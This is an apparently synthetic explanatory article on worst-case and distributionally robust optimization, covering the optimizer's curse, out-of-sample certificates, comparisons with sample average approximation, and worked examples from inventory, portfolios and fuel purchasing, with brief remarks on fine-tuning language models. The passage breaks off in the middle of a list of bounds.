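# Does worst-case optimization deliver safety out of sample? Evidence from portfolios, inventory and scheduling, and what it predicts for fine-tuning language models

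## What worst-case optimization is and what it promises

Worst-case optimization is a family of mathematical methods for making decisions when the numbers behind them may be wrong. The decision-maker defines a set of cases that could occur, works out how each available decision would fare in its worst case, and chooses the decision that fares best there. Engineers apply these methods to structures, investors to portfolios and retailers to stock, and machine-learning researchers have adapted them to train models. Their appeal is safety "out of sample", meaning on new data or in real use. A decision that allows for the worst case should plausibly hold up better there than an ordinary one, which is chosen because it looks best on the estimates. A worst-case decision can also be so cautious that it does worse than the ordinary one nearly all the time.

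### From the best estimate to the worst case

Every problem of this kind has a decision, x, which is under the decision-maker's control, and an unknown, u, which is not. A retailer picks the number of coats to order (x) before learning how many customers will want one (u). The two together determine a cost, cost(x, u). The ordinary procedure puts the best available estimate, û, in place of the unknown and solves

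min over x of cost(x, û).

The *nominal solution* is the decision that is optimal if the estimates are exactly right. When the decision-maker has a record of past cases instead of a single estimate, the usual counterpart is *empirical optimization*, which minimizes the average cost over the observed data. Operations researchers call this sample average approximation (SAA).

*Robust optimization* gives up the single estimate. The decision-maker chooses an *uncertainty set* U, the set of parameter values to guard against, and solves

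min over x of max over u in U of cost(x, u).

The inner part of the formula finds, for each candidate decision, the value in U that gives the highest cost. The outer part then selects the decision for which that highest cost is lowest. The method ignores probabilities, so an unlikely value at the edge of U has as much influence as a likely one in the middle. For this reason, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) judge in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the method can be too conservative for practical use.

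*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) brings probabilities back without trusting any one set of them. Its *ambiguity set* 𝒬 contains probability distributions, for example all those close to the one that the data suggest, and the problem becomes

min over x of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[cost(x, u)],

where E_Q[cost(x, u)] is the average cost if the distribution Q governs the unknown. How far the set reaches depends on a number, the *radius*. As Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in a review also called *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out, DRO turns into ordinary optimization of the average if the set holds only the true distribution, and into robust optimization if it holds every distribution on U.

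To illustrate the rules, suppose option A has an estimated value of 10 and a plausible range of 2 to 18, while option B has an estimated value of 8 and a range of 6 to 10. Higher values are better, so the worst case is the low end of each range. To apply DRO, assume also that each option ends up at one end of its range, that the best guess is even odds, and that the ambiguity set allows the probability of the low end to rise to some cap.

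| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 10 | 8 | A |
| DRO, chance of the low end at most 60% | 8.4 | 7.6 | A |
| DRO, chance of the low end at most 70% | 6.8 | 7.2 | B |
| Robust | 2 | 6 | B |

The decision-maker switches from A to B when the cap passes two thirds. The switch depends only on how much error they want to guard against, since the options themselves stay the same.

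If B turns out to be worth 8, as estimated, the better choice depends on A's true value. If A is worth 7, the robust chooser gets 8, while the nominal chooser gets 7 after expecting 10. If A is worth 10, the nominal chooser gets 10, and the robust chooser has given up 2 for protection that was not needed. The average of such sacrifices over many cases is the *price of robustness*. The robust rule guaranteed at least 6 and yielded 8 in both cases. Its guarantee held even when it made the worse choice, so a guarantee that holds is no evidence that the decision was good.

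Defending caution on grounds of average results requires some reason to believe that the estimate of 10 for A is too high. If options that look like A really yielded 10 on average, and options like B yielded 8, the nominal chooser would average 2 more by always picking A, whatever happened in a single case. There is reason to believe the 10 is too high, even when the estimates are made honestly.

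### Why nominal decisions disappoint

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If ten options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate overstates the true value by 1.54 on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. The average overstatement is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.03 with four, according to the paper's table as reproduced by Ben-Haim (2019) in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

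Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that covers options of unequal value. Call the option with the highest estimate the chosen one, and the option with the highest true value the best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is at most as high. So the overestimate on the chosen option is at least as large as the overestimate on the best option, which averages zero because the estimates played no part in determining which option is best. The average overestimate on the chosen option therefore cannot be negative.

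The size of the expected disappointment depends on the problem. Errors that the options share do less harm, because a mistake about oil prices that inflates the estimate for every project gives none of them an undeserved lead. Real differences between the options also reduce the disappointment, though less than the original paper indicated. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, traced the discrepancy to an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21, not 0.05, although the decision-maker then picks the best option 92% of the time.

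The curse does not always lead to a worse choice. With the ten equal options, the decision-maker expects too much from the option with the luckiest estimate but loses nothing by picking it, because every other option would have been just as good. The choice gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others, since a noisier estimate is more likely to look good by accident. A's range is four times as wide as B's, so A's lead of 2 may be due to noise. Kuhn and colleagues note that other fields have their own names for this effect, including "error maximization" in work on portfolios and "overfitting" in machine learning.

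The robust rule marks A down by 8 and B by only 2. Penalizing the noisier estimate more is correct, but the size of the penalty is harder to defend. If each range covers two standard deviations either side of the estimate, the errors are normal and independent, and the two options are actually equally good, then picking the higher estimate would overstate that option's value by about 1.6 on average. That is far less than the 8 the robust rule takes off A.

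Smith and Winkler instead recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate toward what one expected beforehand and adjusts noisy estimates more. Suppose that comparable options have been worth 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The adjusted values are then 7.6 for A and 7.8 for B, so B wins narrowly without any worst-case reasoning. If the standard deviation is 4, the values become 8.5 and 7.9, and A wins. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker may have no good source for the probabilities this adjustment needs. That objection is fair, but a worst-case method also requires choosing a set and its size, and the table above shows how much the result can depend on that choice.

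### Where the methods came from

Abraham Wald brought the worst-case rule into statistics in 1939, when he proposed minimizing the maximum risk, and he developed the idea in a 1950 book. The entry *Abraham Wald* (2008) in the *International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences* records a dispute over how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. For gains instead of losses, the rule becomes maximin, which means maximizing the minimum. In Wald (1949), *Statistical Decision Functions*, the unknown is already a whole probability distribution, and the mathematics is that of a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, which is close to the structure of DRO. Herbert Scarf applied the idea in 1958 to a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand. A. L. Soyster published a robust form of linear programming in 1973, but little followed until the late 1990s, when Aharon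 Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others found efficient ways to solve large classes of robust problems. The name "distributionally robust optimization" goes back to Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye in 2010. Over the next decade, researchers began to build ambiguity sets around the observed data, with a radius that can shrink as data accumulate, which made DRO a method for learning from samples.

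### What the methods promise

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give an exact form of the promise for this newer, data-driven kind of DRO. The decision-maker has N independent observations from an unknown distribution, builds an ambiguity set around them and solves the DRO problem. The worst-case value that comes out is the *certificate*, a bound on the real result that is available before anyone acts on the decision. The guarantee is

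Probability(real expected cost ≤ certificate) ≥ 1 − β,

where β is a small number such as 0.05 and the probability refers to the luck of the draw in the N observations. The opposite event, a real expected cost above the certificate, is *out-of-sample disappointment*. The reasoning behind the guarantee is simple. If the true distribution lies inside the ambiguity set, the real expected cost cannot exceed the highest expected cost in the set. The statistical work consists in finding a radius large enough for the set to contain the truth with probability 1 − β.

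A bound is a limited promise, because anyone can obtain a very reliable one by making the set so large that the bound is too loose to be useful. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn write that the lowest possible real cost is out of reach because nobody knows the true distribution, so they pursue a "more modest but achievable goal", a low certificate with high reliability. They also claim, more boldly, that the worst-case approach mitigates the optimizer's curse. That could mean a smaller gap between forecast and result, which a pessimistic forecast does much to produce, or better decisions, which only a comparison with the nominal or empirical solution on fresh data can establish.

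A third claim is that protection often sacrifices very little performance under expected conditions. The best-known illustration is a bracket made of thin bars. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) computed the design that is stiffest under one expected load. They measured stiffness by compliance, the energy the structure stores as it bends (lower is better), and scaled the figures so that this nominal design scored 1. Under a stray load a tenth the size of the expected one, its compliance could exceed 3,360. A robust design with the same volume of material scored 1.0024 under the expected load and at worst 1.003 under the stray ones. Their explanation is that practical problems tend to have many nearly optimal solutions. The nominal method usually picks one on the edge of the set of these solutions, where a small change in the data can be ruinous, while the robust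 method picks one further inside and gives up very little. They found much the same in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), where robust solutions to 90 linear programs from a standard test collection were almost optimal.

These results are striking, but they concern designs that break and constraints that fail, where a small error in the data can do enormous damage. The stray loads in the bracket example also came from within the set that the robust design guarded against. The two-option example supports caution less, because the estimates for A and B are not close and protection reduces the expected value by a fifth.

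Much of the evidence on how these methods perform on new data comes from three kinds of decision. An investor divides money among assets and has only a limited price history from which to estimate their future returns and how they will move together. A retailer orders stock before knowing demand, and loses money on unsold goods if the order is too large or on missed sales if it is too small. A planner, such as one in a hospital or factory, sets a schedule before knowing how long each job will take.

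A newer use of worst-case optimization is training language models. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape its behaviour. The usual objective is the average error over those examples, which can be low even if the model fails badly on some rare kind of request. An objective that concentrates on the worst cases is therefore appealing as a safety measure.

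## Choosing the measure of safety and the comparison

"Safer out of sample" can mean at least four things. The certificate may hold, so that the real expected cost stays below the stated bound. The average real result may be better. Bad results may be less bad, or results may be less spread out. Or the decision may hold up better under *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions that produced the data and the conditions in which the decision is used. A decision can be safer in one of these senses and worse in the others, as a small stock problem shows.

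A retailer loses $40 on every unsold coat and $60 on every missed sale. Demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 coats, though the retailer does not know this. A nominal retailer orders its forecast of 100. A cautious one guards against any demand from 80 to 120, and a very cautious one against any demand from 0 to 500. The robust order makes the worst loss from unsold coats equal to the worst loss from missed sales, which gives 104 coats for the narrow range and 300 for the wide one.

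| | Order 100 (nominal) | Order 104 (range 80 to 120) | Order 300 (range 0 to 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost predicted or promised | $0 | at most $960 | at most $12,000 |
| Average real cost | $667 | $693 | $8,000 |
| Average cost in the worst third of cases | $1,200 | $960 | $8,800 |
| Gap between best and worst result | $1,200 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Average cost if demand rises by 200 | $12,000 | $11,760 | $667 |
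| Average cost if demand falls by 40 | $1,600 | $1,760 | $9,600 |

The order of 300 is based on such a wide range that its guarantee never fails, but it costs twelve times as much as the nominal order. The order of 104 is a better example of useful caution, since it gives up $27 on average and cuts the cost in the worst third of cases by $240. The row for the worst third shows *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss in a given percentage of the worst cases. In the last two rows, the order of 300 is by far the best under one shift and by far the worst under the other, so a claim that a decision is robust to shift means little unless the shift is specified.

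### Certificates and good decisions

Kuhn and colleagues note that operations researchers commonly judge data-driven decisions by out-of-sample disappointment, which tests the certificate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) treats disappointment and real expected cost as measures "in direct competition".

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn measured both in a simulated market of ten assets, using 200 artificial datasets at each of several sample sizes. As they enlarged the radius, the certificate held more often, while the portfolio's out-of-sample performance improved up to a critical radius and then got worse. In all their simulations, this critical radius was close to the one at which the certificate became almost perfectly reliable, although they could not prove that it must be. Enlarging the radius well past that point therefore adds almost no reliability and makes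 the portfolio worse.

They also gave the ordinary SAA portfolio a certificate by adding a constant to its predicted cost, without changing the portfolio. They estimated how large the constant needed to be by drawing repeated resamples from the data (bootstrapping). The padded certificate held about as often as they had specified, while the robust ones held more often than that. So a reliable certificate does not require a robust decision. They also showed that in one version of the retailer's problem, where the model puts no limits on demand, the worst-case expected cost equals the sample average plus a fixed multiple of the radius. DRO and SAA then choose the same order at every radius, and DRO only adds padding to the predicted cost.

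When demand has known limits, the orders can differ, and requiring a reliable certificate can lead to costly orders. Esteban-Pérez and Morales (2019), in *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints*, simulated a product with demand between 0 and 1, a cost of 4 per unsold unit and 2 per unit of unmet demand. They raised the radius until the certificate exceeded the lowest achievable cost in at least 95% of 1,000 runs. With only two observations, this took a radius of 1. No two distributions on that range are more than 1 apart, so the ambiguity set contained every possible distribution, and the robust order was a third of the maximum demand regardless of the observations. The paper describes the method's orders as costly and overconservative on average, especially with small samples.

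The set that supports a guarantee may also be far larger than the set that performs best. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) gives three radii for a single problem with 1,024 observations. A theoretical formula gives about 8.90, bootstrapping gives about 0.129, and choosing the radius that performs best on held-out data gives a value on the order of 0.001. If a paper's theorem and its experiments use different radii, the guarantee does not cover the decisions that did well, so it is worth checking whether the radii match.

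### Three rivals

A robust decision most easily beats the nominal or SAA solution, which the optimizer's curse affects most. When data are scarce, almost any method that pulls the decision away from the apparent best option is likely to help, and worst-case reasoning is only one such method. Others include regularization, which penalizes extreme decisions, and shrinkage, which moves estimates or decisions partway toward a default.

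Robust optimization and regularization are sometimes the same method under different names. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) points out that robust versions of regression reproduce the penalties of lasso and ridge regression, two standard forms of regularization. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (Gao, Arora and Huang, 2022) derives a similar result for decisions made in several stages. If only the cost coefficients are uncertain, its robust problem is SAA with a penalty or limit on the size of the decision. So when a robust method beats plain SAA, the result may show only that some shrinkage was better than none.

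The comparison is also lopsided, because the robust method has a radius to tune and SAA has nothing. A fairer rival has its own adjustable number, tuned on the same data. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests a cheap candidate. It computes the SAA decision and the fully robust decision once each on the full data, and blends them as

(1 − λ) × SAA decision + λ × robust decision,

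with λ, a number between 0 and 1, chosen for its results on held-out data. If this blend does as well as DRO at its best radius, then searching for the worst distribution at each radius contributed nothing to the result. One end of the blend is still a worst-case decision, so a stricter test would shrink toward a default that involves no worst case at all.

The last comparison is with a naive rule that makes little or no use of the data, such as splitting money equally among assets or ordering last year's quantity plus a fixed margin. This comparison shows whether the optimization was worth doing. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) reports success with a new way of choosing the radius, but does not claim to beat naive benchmarks on raw return. Those benchmarks also still had strong Sharpe ratios (the return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility).

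A robust decision that beats all three alternatives is good evidence for the worst-case principle. If it beats SAA but only ties with a tuned, regularized version of SAA, the method may still be useful, but its improvement over SAA comes from shrinkage.

### Tuning on the test data

If the test data influence the choice of radius, the test is no longer fair. This is called *leakage*, and it often happens by accident. To avoid it, the analyst splits the data into three parts. She computes decisions on the training data at many candidate radii, picks the radius that does best on the validation data, and measures the result on test data that played no part in either step. In *k-fold cross-validation*, the training and validation data swap roles several times, so that every observation outside the test data serves both purposes.

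Leakage is another case of the optimizer's curse, in which the options are the radii. Suppose that seven radii all perform exactly as well as SAA, and that the measured advantage of each has an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The best of the seven will then appear to beat SAA by 1.35 standard deviations on average. In practice the bias is smaller, because the radii are all evaluated on the same test data and their errors are therefore correlated.

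Gao and colleagues appear to have used the test data to choose their settings in one of their two main experiments. They simulated monthly returns on five funds and compared SAA with their robust model and with a second cautious method, which minimizes the average loss in the worst cases. They tried seven radii for the robust model and four settings for the second method, and write that they tuned these "according to the best out-of-sample performance". They describe a training set and a testing set but no validation set. Both cautious methods consistently beat SAA on average. This was close to inevitable, because the smallest radius, 0.001, makes the robust problem almost identical to SAA, so the best of the seven could hardly do much worse.

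Their other experiment avoids this problem by reporting results separately for radii of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The robust decision had a better average than SAA at all three. This is evidence in its favour, but the setting suited it, with between two and ten training scenarios per stage, and its advantage shrank as the number of scenarios grew. The experiment compared it only with SAA, so we can't tell whether the advantage came from the worst-case principle or from shrinkage.

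A researcher can look up the best radius as long as it is labeled as a ceiling. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn looked it up using 200,000 fresh draws from the true distribution, and stated that no real investor could know the result. They separately reported radii chosen by holding out 20% of the data and by five-fold cross-validation. The robust portfolios still tended to beat SAA with these achievable radii.

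Tuning by validation uses data that may already be scarce. In the simulations of *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)*, choosing the radius by validation took 24 of the 60 available months. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* cites work by Gupta and Rusmevichientong in which holdout and cross-validation could all perform poorly on large problems with little data. Robust methods should help most under these conditions, which also make them hardest to test.

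Leakage can also affect certificates. If the radius is chosen so that a certificate holds 95% of the time on the same data used to evaluate it, that success rate is a setting of the experiment and can't count as a finding. *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) sets the radius so that the certificate holds in 95% of validation batches, and states that the certificate was not checked on further held-out data. Esteban-Pérez and Morales likewise set their radii for the retailer's problem by trial and error on the 1,000 runs themselves, though they recommend bootstrapping or cross-validation in practice and used bootstrapping in a later example.

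### From simulation to field test

Most of the experiments above are simulations, which are the weakest evidence about real use. They are excellent for understanding a method, because the researcher knows the true distribution and can repeat the test hundreds of times. But the test data usually come from the same distribution as the training data, so there is no shift unless the researcher adds it. Gao and colleagues, for example, assumed for convenience that returns in different periods were independent.

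A historical backtest uses real data, usually with a *rolling window*. With 20 years of monthly returns, the analyst uses months 1 to 60 to compute a portfolio, including any tuning of the radius, and records its return in month 61. The window then moves forward by one month, so that months 2 to 61 determine the portfolio for month 62, and so on. This produces 180 results, each from a portfolio chosen without later data, and the test includes real shifts in the market. The weakness is that there is only one history to test on. The worst 5% of 180 months is nine months, perhaps from two crises, so a difference in CVaR can depend on very few events. Backtests also make a method look better than it is if the analyst ignores trading costs, includes only assets that survived, or reruns the test with new settings until the results look good.

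In a before-and-after comparison, an organisation adopts the method and compares its results with earlier ones, as some hospitals have done with schedules. The results reflect the effects of staff overriding the plan and data arriving late, which no backtest includes. However, other things change at the same time, and organisations tend to adopt new methods after an unusually bad period, when results would probably have improved anyway. If the old schedule was drawn up by hand, an improvement on it shows that planning software helps, but gives almost no evidence about whether the software should plan for the worst case.

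A controlled field test deals with most of these problems. A chain of shops could randomly assign the robust method to some branches and a tuned non-robust method to the rest over the same months. This gives the best evidence about average results. It gives weaker evidence about disasters, because the trial may end before one occurs, and a cautious method looks wasteful in a mild season. Simulated stress tests are therefore still necessary for rare events, even after a good field test.

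### When no failures have occurred

Suppose that a decision comes through 300 independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. Bringing the bound down to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

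A record with no failures is also weak evidence that the robust decision is safer than the nominal one. A nominal decision that fails in one of every 200 trials on average would still have a 22% chance of no failures in 300 trials, so both decisions need to be tested on the same trials.

The calculation requires independent trials, and 300 days from one calm year, or 300 rewordings of the same 30 requests to a language model, contain much less information than 300 independent trials would. The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the trials. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1%. But someone trying to misuse the model will look for other kinds of requests, for which the test gives no bound.

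## What theory predicts about a robust decision's real performance

A theorem covers every problem that meets its assumptions, including cases no one has tested. Theory gives robust decisions a firm guarantee about their certificates but is much less favourable about their average cost. With plenty of data and no distribution shift, robust methods have no real advantage over SAA on average and can easily do worse.

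### What the certificate proves

If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, a decision's real expected cost cannot exceed its certificate, which is its highest expected cost over the set. This is as true of the SAA decision as of the robust one. Robust optimization finds the decision with the lowest certificate, which is useful to someone who must promise a budget in advance, but a lower certificate does not imply a lower real expected cost. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, adds that the guarantee does not cover the *optimality gap*, the difference between the real expected cost of the chosen decision and that of the best possible one.

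Certificates from DRO still have a practical advantage over computing the SAA decision on half of the data and estimating its cost on the other half. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Robust Sample Average Approximation*, object that splitting wastes half the data and that the usual bound relies on a normal approximation that can fail badly. Their method uses all the data to choose the decision. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution that a standard statistical test would not reject given the data, so if the test wrongly rejects the true distribution at most 5% of the time, the set contains it at least 95% of the time.

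### Why SAA is hard to beat with plenty of data

Lam's theorem compares SAA with any method that has a tuning number λ and reduces to SAA when λ is zero. In DRO, λ measures how much robustness the method applies. The theorem has five main assumptions:

- The observations are independent and come from the distribution that the decision will face.
- The expected cost is smooth around the best decision, x*.
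- The method's decision responds smoothly to the data and to λ.
- The number of decision variables stays fixed while the sample grows.
- λ shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

Under these conditions, no choice of λ improves on SAA in large samples. This holds for the average optimality gap, the average squared gap (which counts large gaps more heavily), and any other penalty that rises with the gap at a constant or increasing rate. The result covers ordinary regularization as well as the main kinds of DRO built around the observed data.

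The reasoning starts from the fact that a smooth expected cost is flat at its minimum. Close to x*, the gap is therefore approximately

½ (x̂ − x*)ᵀ H (x̂ − x*),

where x̂ is the chosen decision and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the expected cost curves upward. The error in the decision has two parts,

x̂ − x* ≈ noise + λK.

The noise comes from the luck of the sample and has a size of about 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. K is the direction and rate at which robustness moves the decision. Substituting this into the gap gives

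½ noiseᵀ H noise + ½ λ² Kᵀ H K + λ Kᵀ H noise.

The first term is the gap of the SAA decision. The second is never negative, so it never reduces the gap. The third makes the gap more variable but averages zero, because the noise is equally likely to raise or lower it.

To see this in numbers, suppose that a firm will need 2 units of fuel next year and must decide how many units, x, to buy and store now. Storing 1 unit is cheapest if the price stays the same, and any other amount adds ½(x − 1)² to the cost. Each unit that the firm leaves until later exposes it to the change in price, u, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Leaving out fixed expenses, the cost is

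cost(x, u) = ½(x − 1)² + (2 − x)u.

The best decision is to store 1 unit. The SAA firm doesn't know that prices stay level on average, so it stores 1 plus the average of the price changes it has observed. With 100 observations, that average has a variance of 1/100, and the firm's expected gap is ½ × 0.01 = 0.005. A robust firm guards against price rises by storing 0.1 more than the SAA firm (in the notation above, H = K = 1 and λ = 0.1). Its expected gap is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.010, twice the SAA firm's.

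If sampling noise moves the SAA decision by 0.1 in either direction, the SAA gap is 0.005. The robust firm's extra 0.1 either cancels the noise, leaving no gap, or adds to it, giving an error of 0.2 and a gap of 0.020. Its gap averages 0.010 and varies much more. If the noise is normally distributed, the robust firm is closer than SAA to the best decision in only 31% of samples.

The robust gap depends heavily on how fast λ shrinks as the sample grows. If λ stayed at 0.1 while the sample grew to 10,000, the SAA gap would fall to 0.00005 and the robust gap only to 0.00505, about 100 times as much. If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the robust gap remains twice the SAA gap. If λ shrinks faster, the two methods become practically the same.

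Some ambiguity sets don't shrink to the true distribution as data accumulate. A set that contains every distribution with a given mean and spread, for example, stays large even when the analyst knows both figures exactly. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) shows the consequence in a retail ordering problem. DRO with this kind of set earned the highest out-of-sample profit when data were scarce. In large samples, its profit stayed below that of SAA and of DRO built around the observed data, although it also produced less waste.

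### Less variance for a small increase in cost

The best argument for a little robustness is that it reduces the variance of the cost much more than it raises the expected cost. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) showed in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that a small robust adjustment, of size λ, reduces the variance by an amount of order λ but raises the expected cost only by an amount of order λ².

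The fuel example shows why. Near x = 1, the expected cost barely changes, but the variance, (2 − x)², falls as x increases. Storing 1.1 units instead of 1 raises the expected cost by 0.005 and cuts the variance by 19%, from 1 to 0.81. Storing 1.01 units raises the expected cost by only 0.00005 and still cuts the variance by 2%.

Robust decisions move in this direction because a small amount of robustness amounts to a penalty on variability. Gotoh and co-authors use a version of DRO that lets the worst-case distribution move away from the data at a price. For small λ, it is almost the same as minimizing the average cost plus a multiple of λ times the variance. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive a similar formula for ambiguity sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ. If the radius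 ε is small, the worst-case expected cost is about

mean + √(2ε) × standard deviation.

A radius of 0.02 therefore adds a fifth of the standard deviation to the expected cost of each decision.

On real data, a robust decision can greatly reduce variance for a small loss in average performance. Gotoh and colleagues computed portfolios of ten industry groups from 50 monthly returns. The robust portfolios had lower estimated expected utility than the SAA portfolio at every setting, so they would have failed a test based on the average alone. But one setting reduced the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. In a second example, a model for classifying breast tumours, the setting with the best average fit improved that fit by 1.1% and cut the variance by 33%. These estimates come from resampling the data used to make the decisions, so they apply only if the future resembles those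 data.

Lam replies that the relevant variance is that of the chosen decision's expected cost, not that of the cost of a single use. The expected cost varies because another sample would have led to another decision, while the cost of a single use varies because nobody can predict u. Lam's theorem concerns only the variation in expected cost. Over many uses of the decision, the variation between single uses mostly averages out. Suppose the fuel firm applies its decision to 10,000 purchases with independent price changes. The standard deviation of its average cost is then about 0.01 without the robust adjustment and 0.009 with it. The adjustment adds 0.005 to the average cost, so it isn't worth making for a 0.001 reduction in standard deviation.

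A firm that buys fuel only once, or a pensioner with one retirement portfolio, faces a standard deviation of either 1 or 0.9, and many people would gladly give up 0.005 to get the lower one. Anyone who has to live with a single bad outcome has good reason to side with Gotoh and co-authors.

Lam also argues that people who dislike risk should include that dislike in the cost function, using SAA to minimize either CVaR or the average cost plus a variance penalty. This is a strong objection, because DRO with a small radius does approximately the same thing. It does reduce variance, but by penalizing variability, which doesn't require an ambiguity set. Variance is also an imperfect measure of safety, since it counts unusually good results as well as bad ones. The firm that stores more fuel loses less when prices rise, but it also gains less when they fall.

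### Small samples and the case for optimism

Lam's theorem ignores terms that vanish quickly as the sample grows, and these can favour robustness when data are scarce. In the fuel example, a robust method does more than add a constant to the SAA decision. If the firm knows that the variance of price changes is 1 and penalizes variance with weight λ/2, it minimizes

½(x − 1)² + (2 − x)ū + (λ/2)(2 − x)²,

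where ū is the average price change in its sample. The solution is

x = 1 + (ū + λ)/(1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ damps the noise in ū. At λ = 0.1, this reduces the robust firm's expected gap from 0.010 to about 0.0083, which is still worse than SAA's 0.005. The best choice is λ = 1/n = 0.01, where the robust firm's expected gap is 0.00495, only 1% smaller than SAA's.

In *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) proved that this pattern holds generally for smooth problems of this type, with the best adjustment of order 1/n and the gain of order 1/n². The SAA gap is of order 1/n, so doubling the data roughly halves the gain as a share of the gap. This is consistent with Lam's theorem, which concerns the limit in which the gain has disappeared.

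They also proved that the best adjustment is sometimes optimistic. *Distributionally optimistic optimization* plans for the most favourable distribution near the data instead of the most damaging one. Apart from borderline cases, either a small pessimistic adjustment or a small optimistic one beats SAA on average. In the simplest smooth problems, the pessimistic adjustment is better if it makes the decision less sensitive to which sample was drawn, and the optimistic one is better if pessimism would make the decision more sensitive.

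Their example is a product that a shop buys for 9 and sells for 10. Demand is usually a little above 250 units, but in a tenth of cases it falls below 250, often by a lot. The best order is 250. A cautious shop orders less, in a range where observations are rare, so its order depends heavily on a few days of low demand. With 30 observations, SAA earned 189 on average. No pessimistic adjustment beat it, but the best optimistic adjustment earned 193. The real gain is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because at the stated prices and demand even a shop that knew the true distribution could average only about 191, so the simulation must contain some error.

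Optimism makes the profit more variable and more sensitive to errors in the estimated distribution, so it is the wrong choice for someone who wants safety. It is also hard to tell from the data whether optimism or pessimism is the right adjustment. When Gotoh and colleagues used bootstrapping to choose between them, it picked the correct one in 88% of simulations with 30 observations but only 49% with 15. The choice was no better than chance in small samples, where the potential gain is largest.

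None of this rules out larger gains in particular problems. Bertsimas and colleagues found that their robust method gave much more stable decisions than SAA in small and moderate samples of inventory and portfolio data, with comparable or better performance. In large samples the two methods performed similarly, as expected from Lam's theorem. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) also reports improvements over SAA in 200 simulated samples of 50 observations. But it used the out-of-sample cost to choose the strength of the adjustment separately for each sample, so a real user could at best match its results.

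Lam names two further settings in which SAA can perform much worse than other methods. One is high dimension, where there are many decision variables relative to the number of observations. The noise is then large, so a method that removes much of it can do better overall even if it adds some bias. For instance, the lasso does very well when most of the true coefficients are zero, and the forms of DRO that reproduce its penalty share this advantage. A portfolio of several hundred stocks with five years of monthly returns is much closer to this setting than to the one in the theorem.

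The other setting is a problem that isn't smooth, where the SAA gap may shrink only like 1/√n instead of 1/n. With 10,000 observations, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constants. In certain examples, a form of DRO that penalizes variance restores the faster rate. A kink in the cost function isn't enough to put a problem in this class. For example, a retailer's cost has a kink where the order equals demand, but averaging over a smooth demand distribution removes it.

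### When conditions change

The theorem assumes that the decision faces the distribution that produced the data, which a user of robust methods may doubt. Suppose the fuel firm makes its decision from 100 observations, and the average price change then moves from zero to 0.1 or to −0.1. The expected costs are as follows, where negative figures are savings.

| Average price change after the decision | SAA decision | Robust decision (0.1 more fuel) |
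|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shift) | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 (prices rise) | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| −0.1 (prices fall) | −0.095 | −0.080 |

The robust decision does better if prices rise, because it is already closer to the new best decision. If prices fall, it loses three times as much as it gains from a rise, though fuel is cheap then. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the robust firm pays 0.005 more on average, the same as if prices didn't change. Robustness therefore lowers the average cost only if harmful shifts are more likely or larger than helpful ones. In this example, prices have to rise by more than 0.05 on average.

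Until recently, theory had little to offer on this question. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink to zero as data accumulate. That makes DRO a remedy for overfitting, since a vanishing set cannot protect against a lasting change. They instead bound the optimality gap after a shift, measuring the size of the shift by Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Leaving out terms that the methods have in common, the bounds are

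- SAA: L × (distance from the old distribution to the new one),
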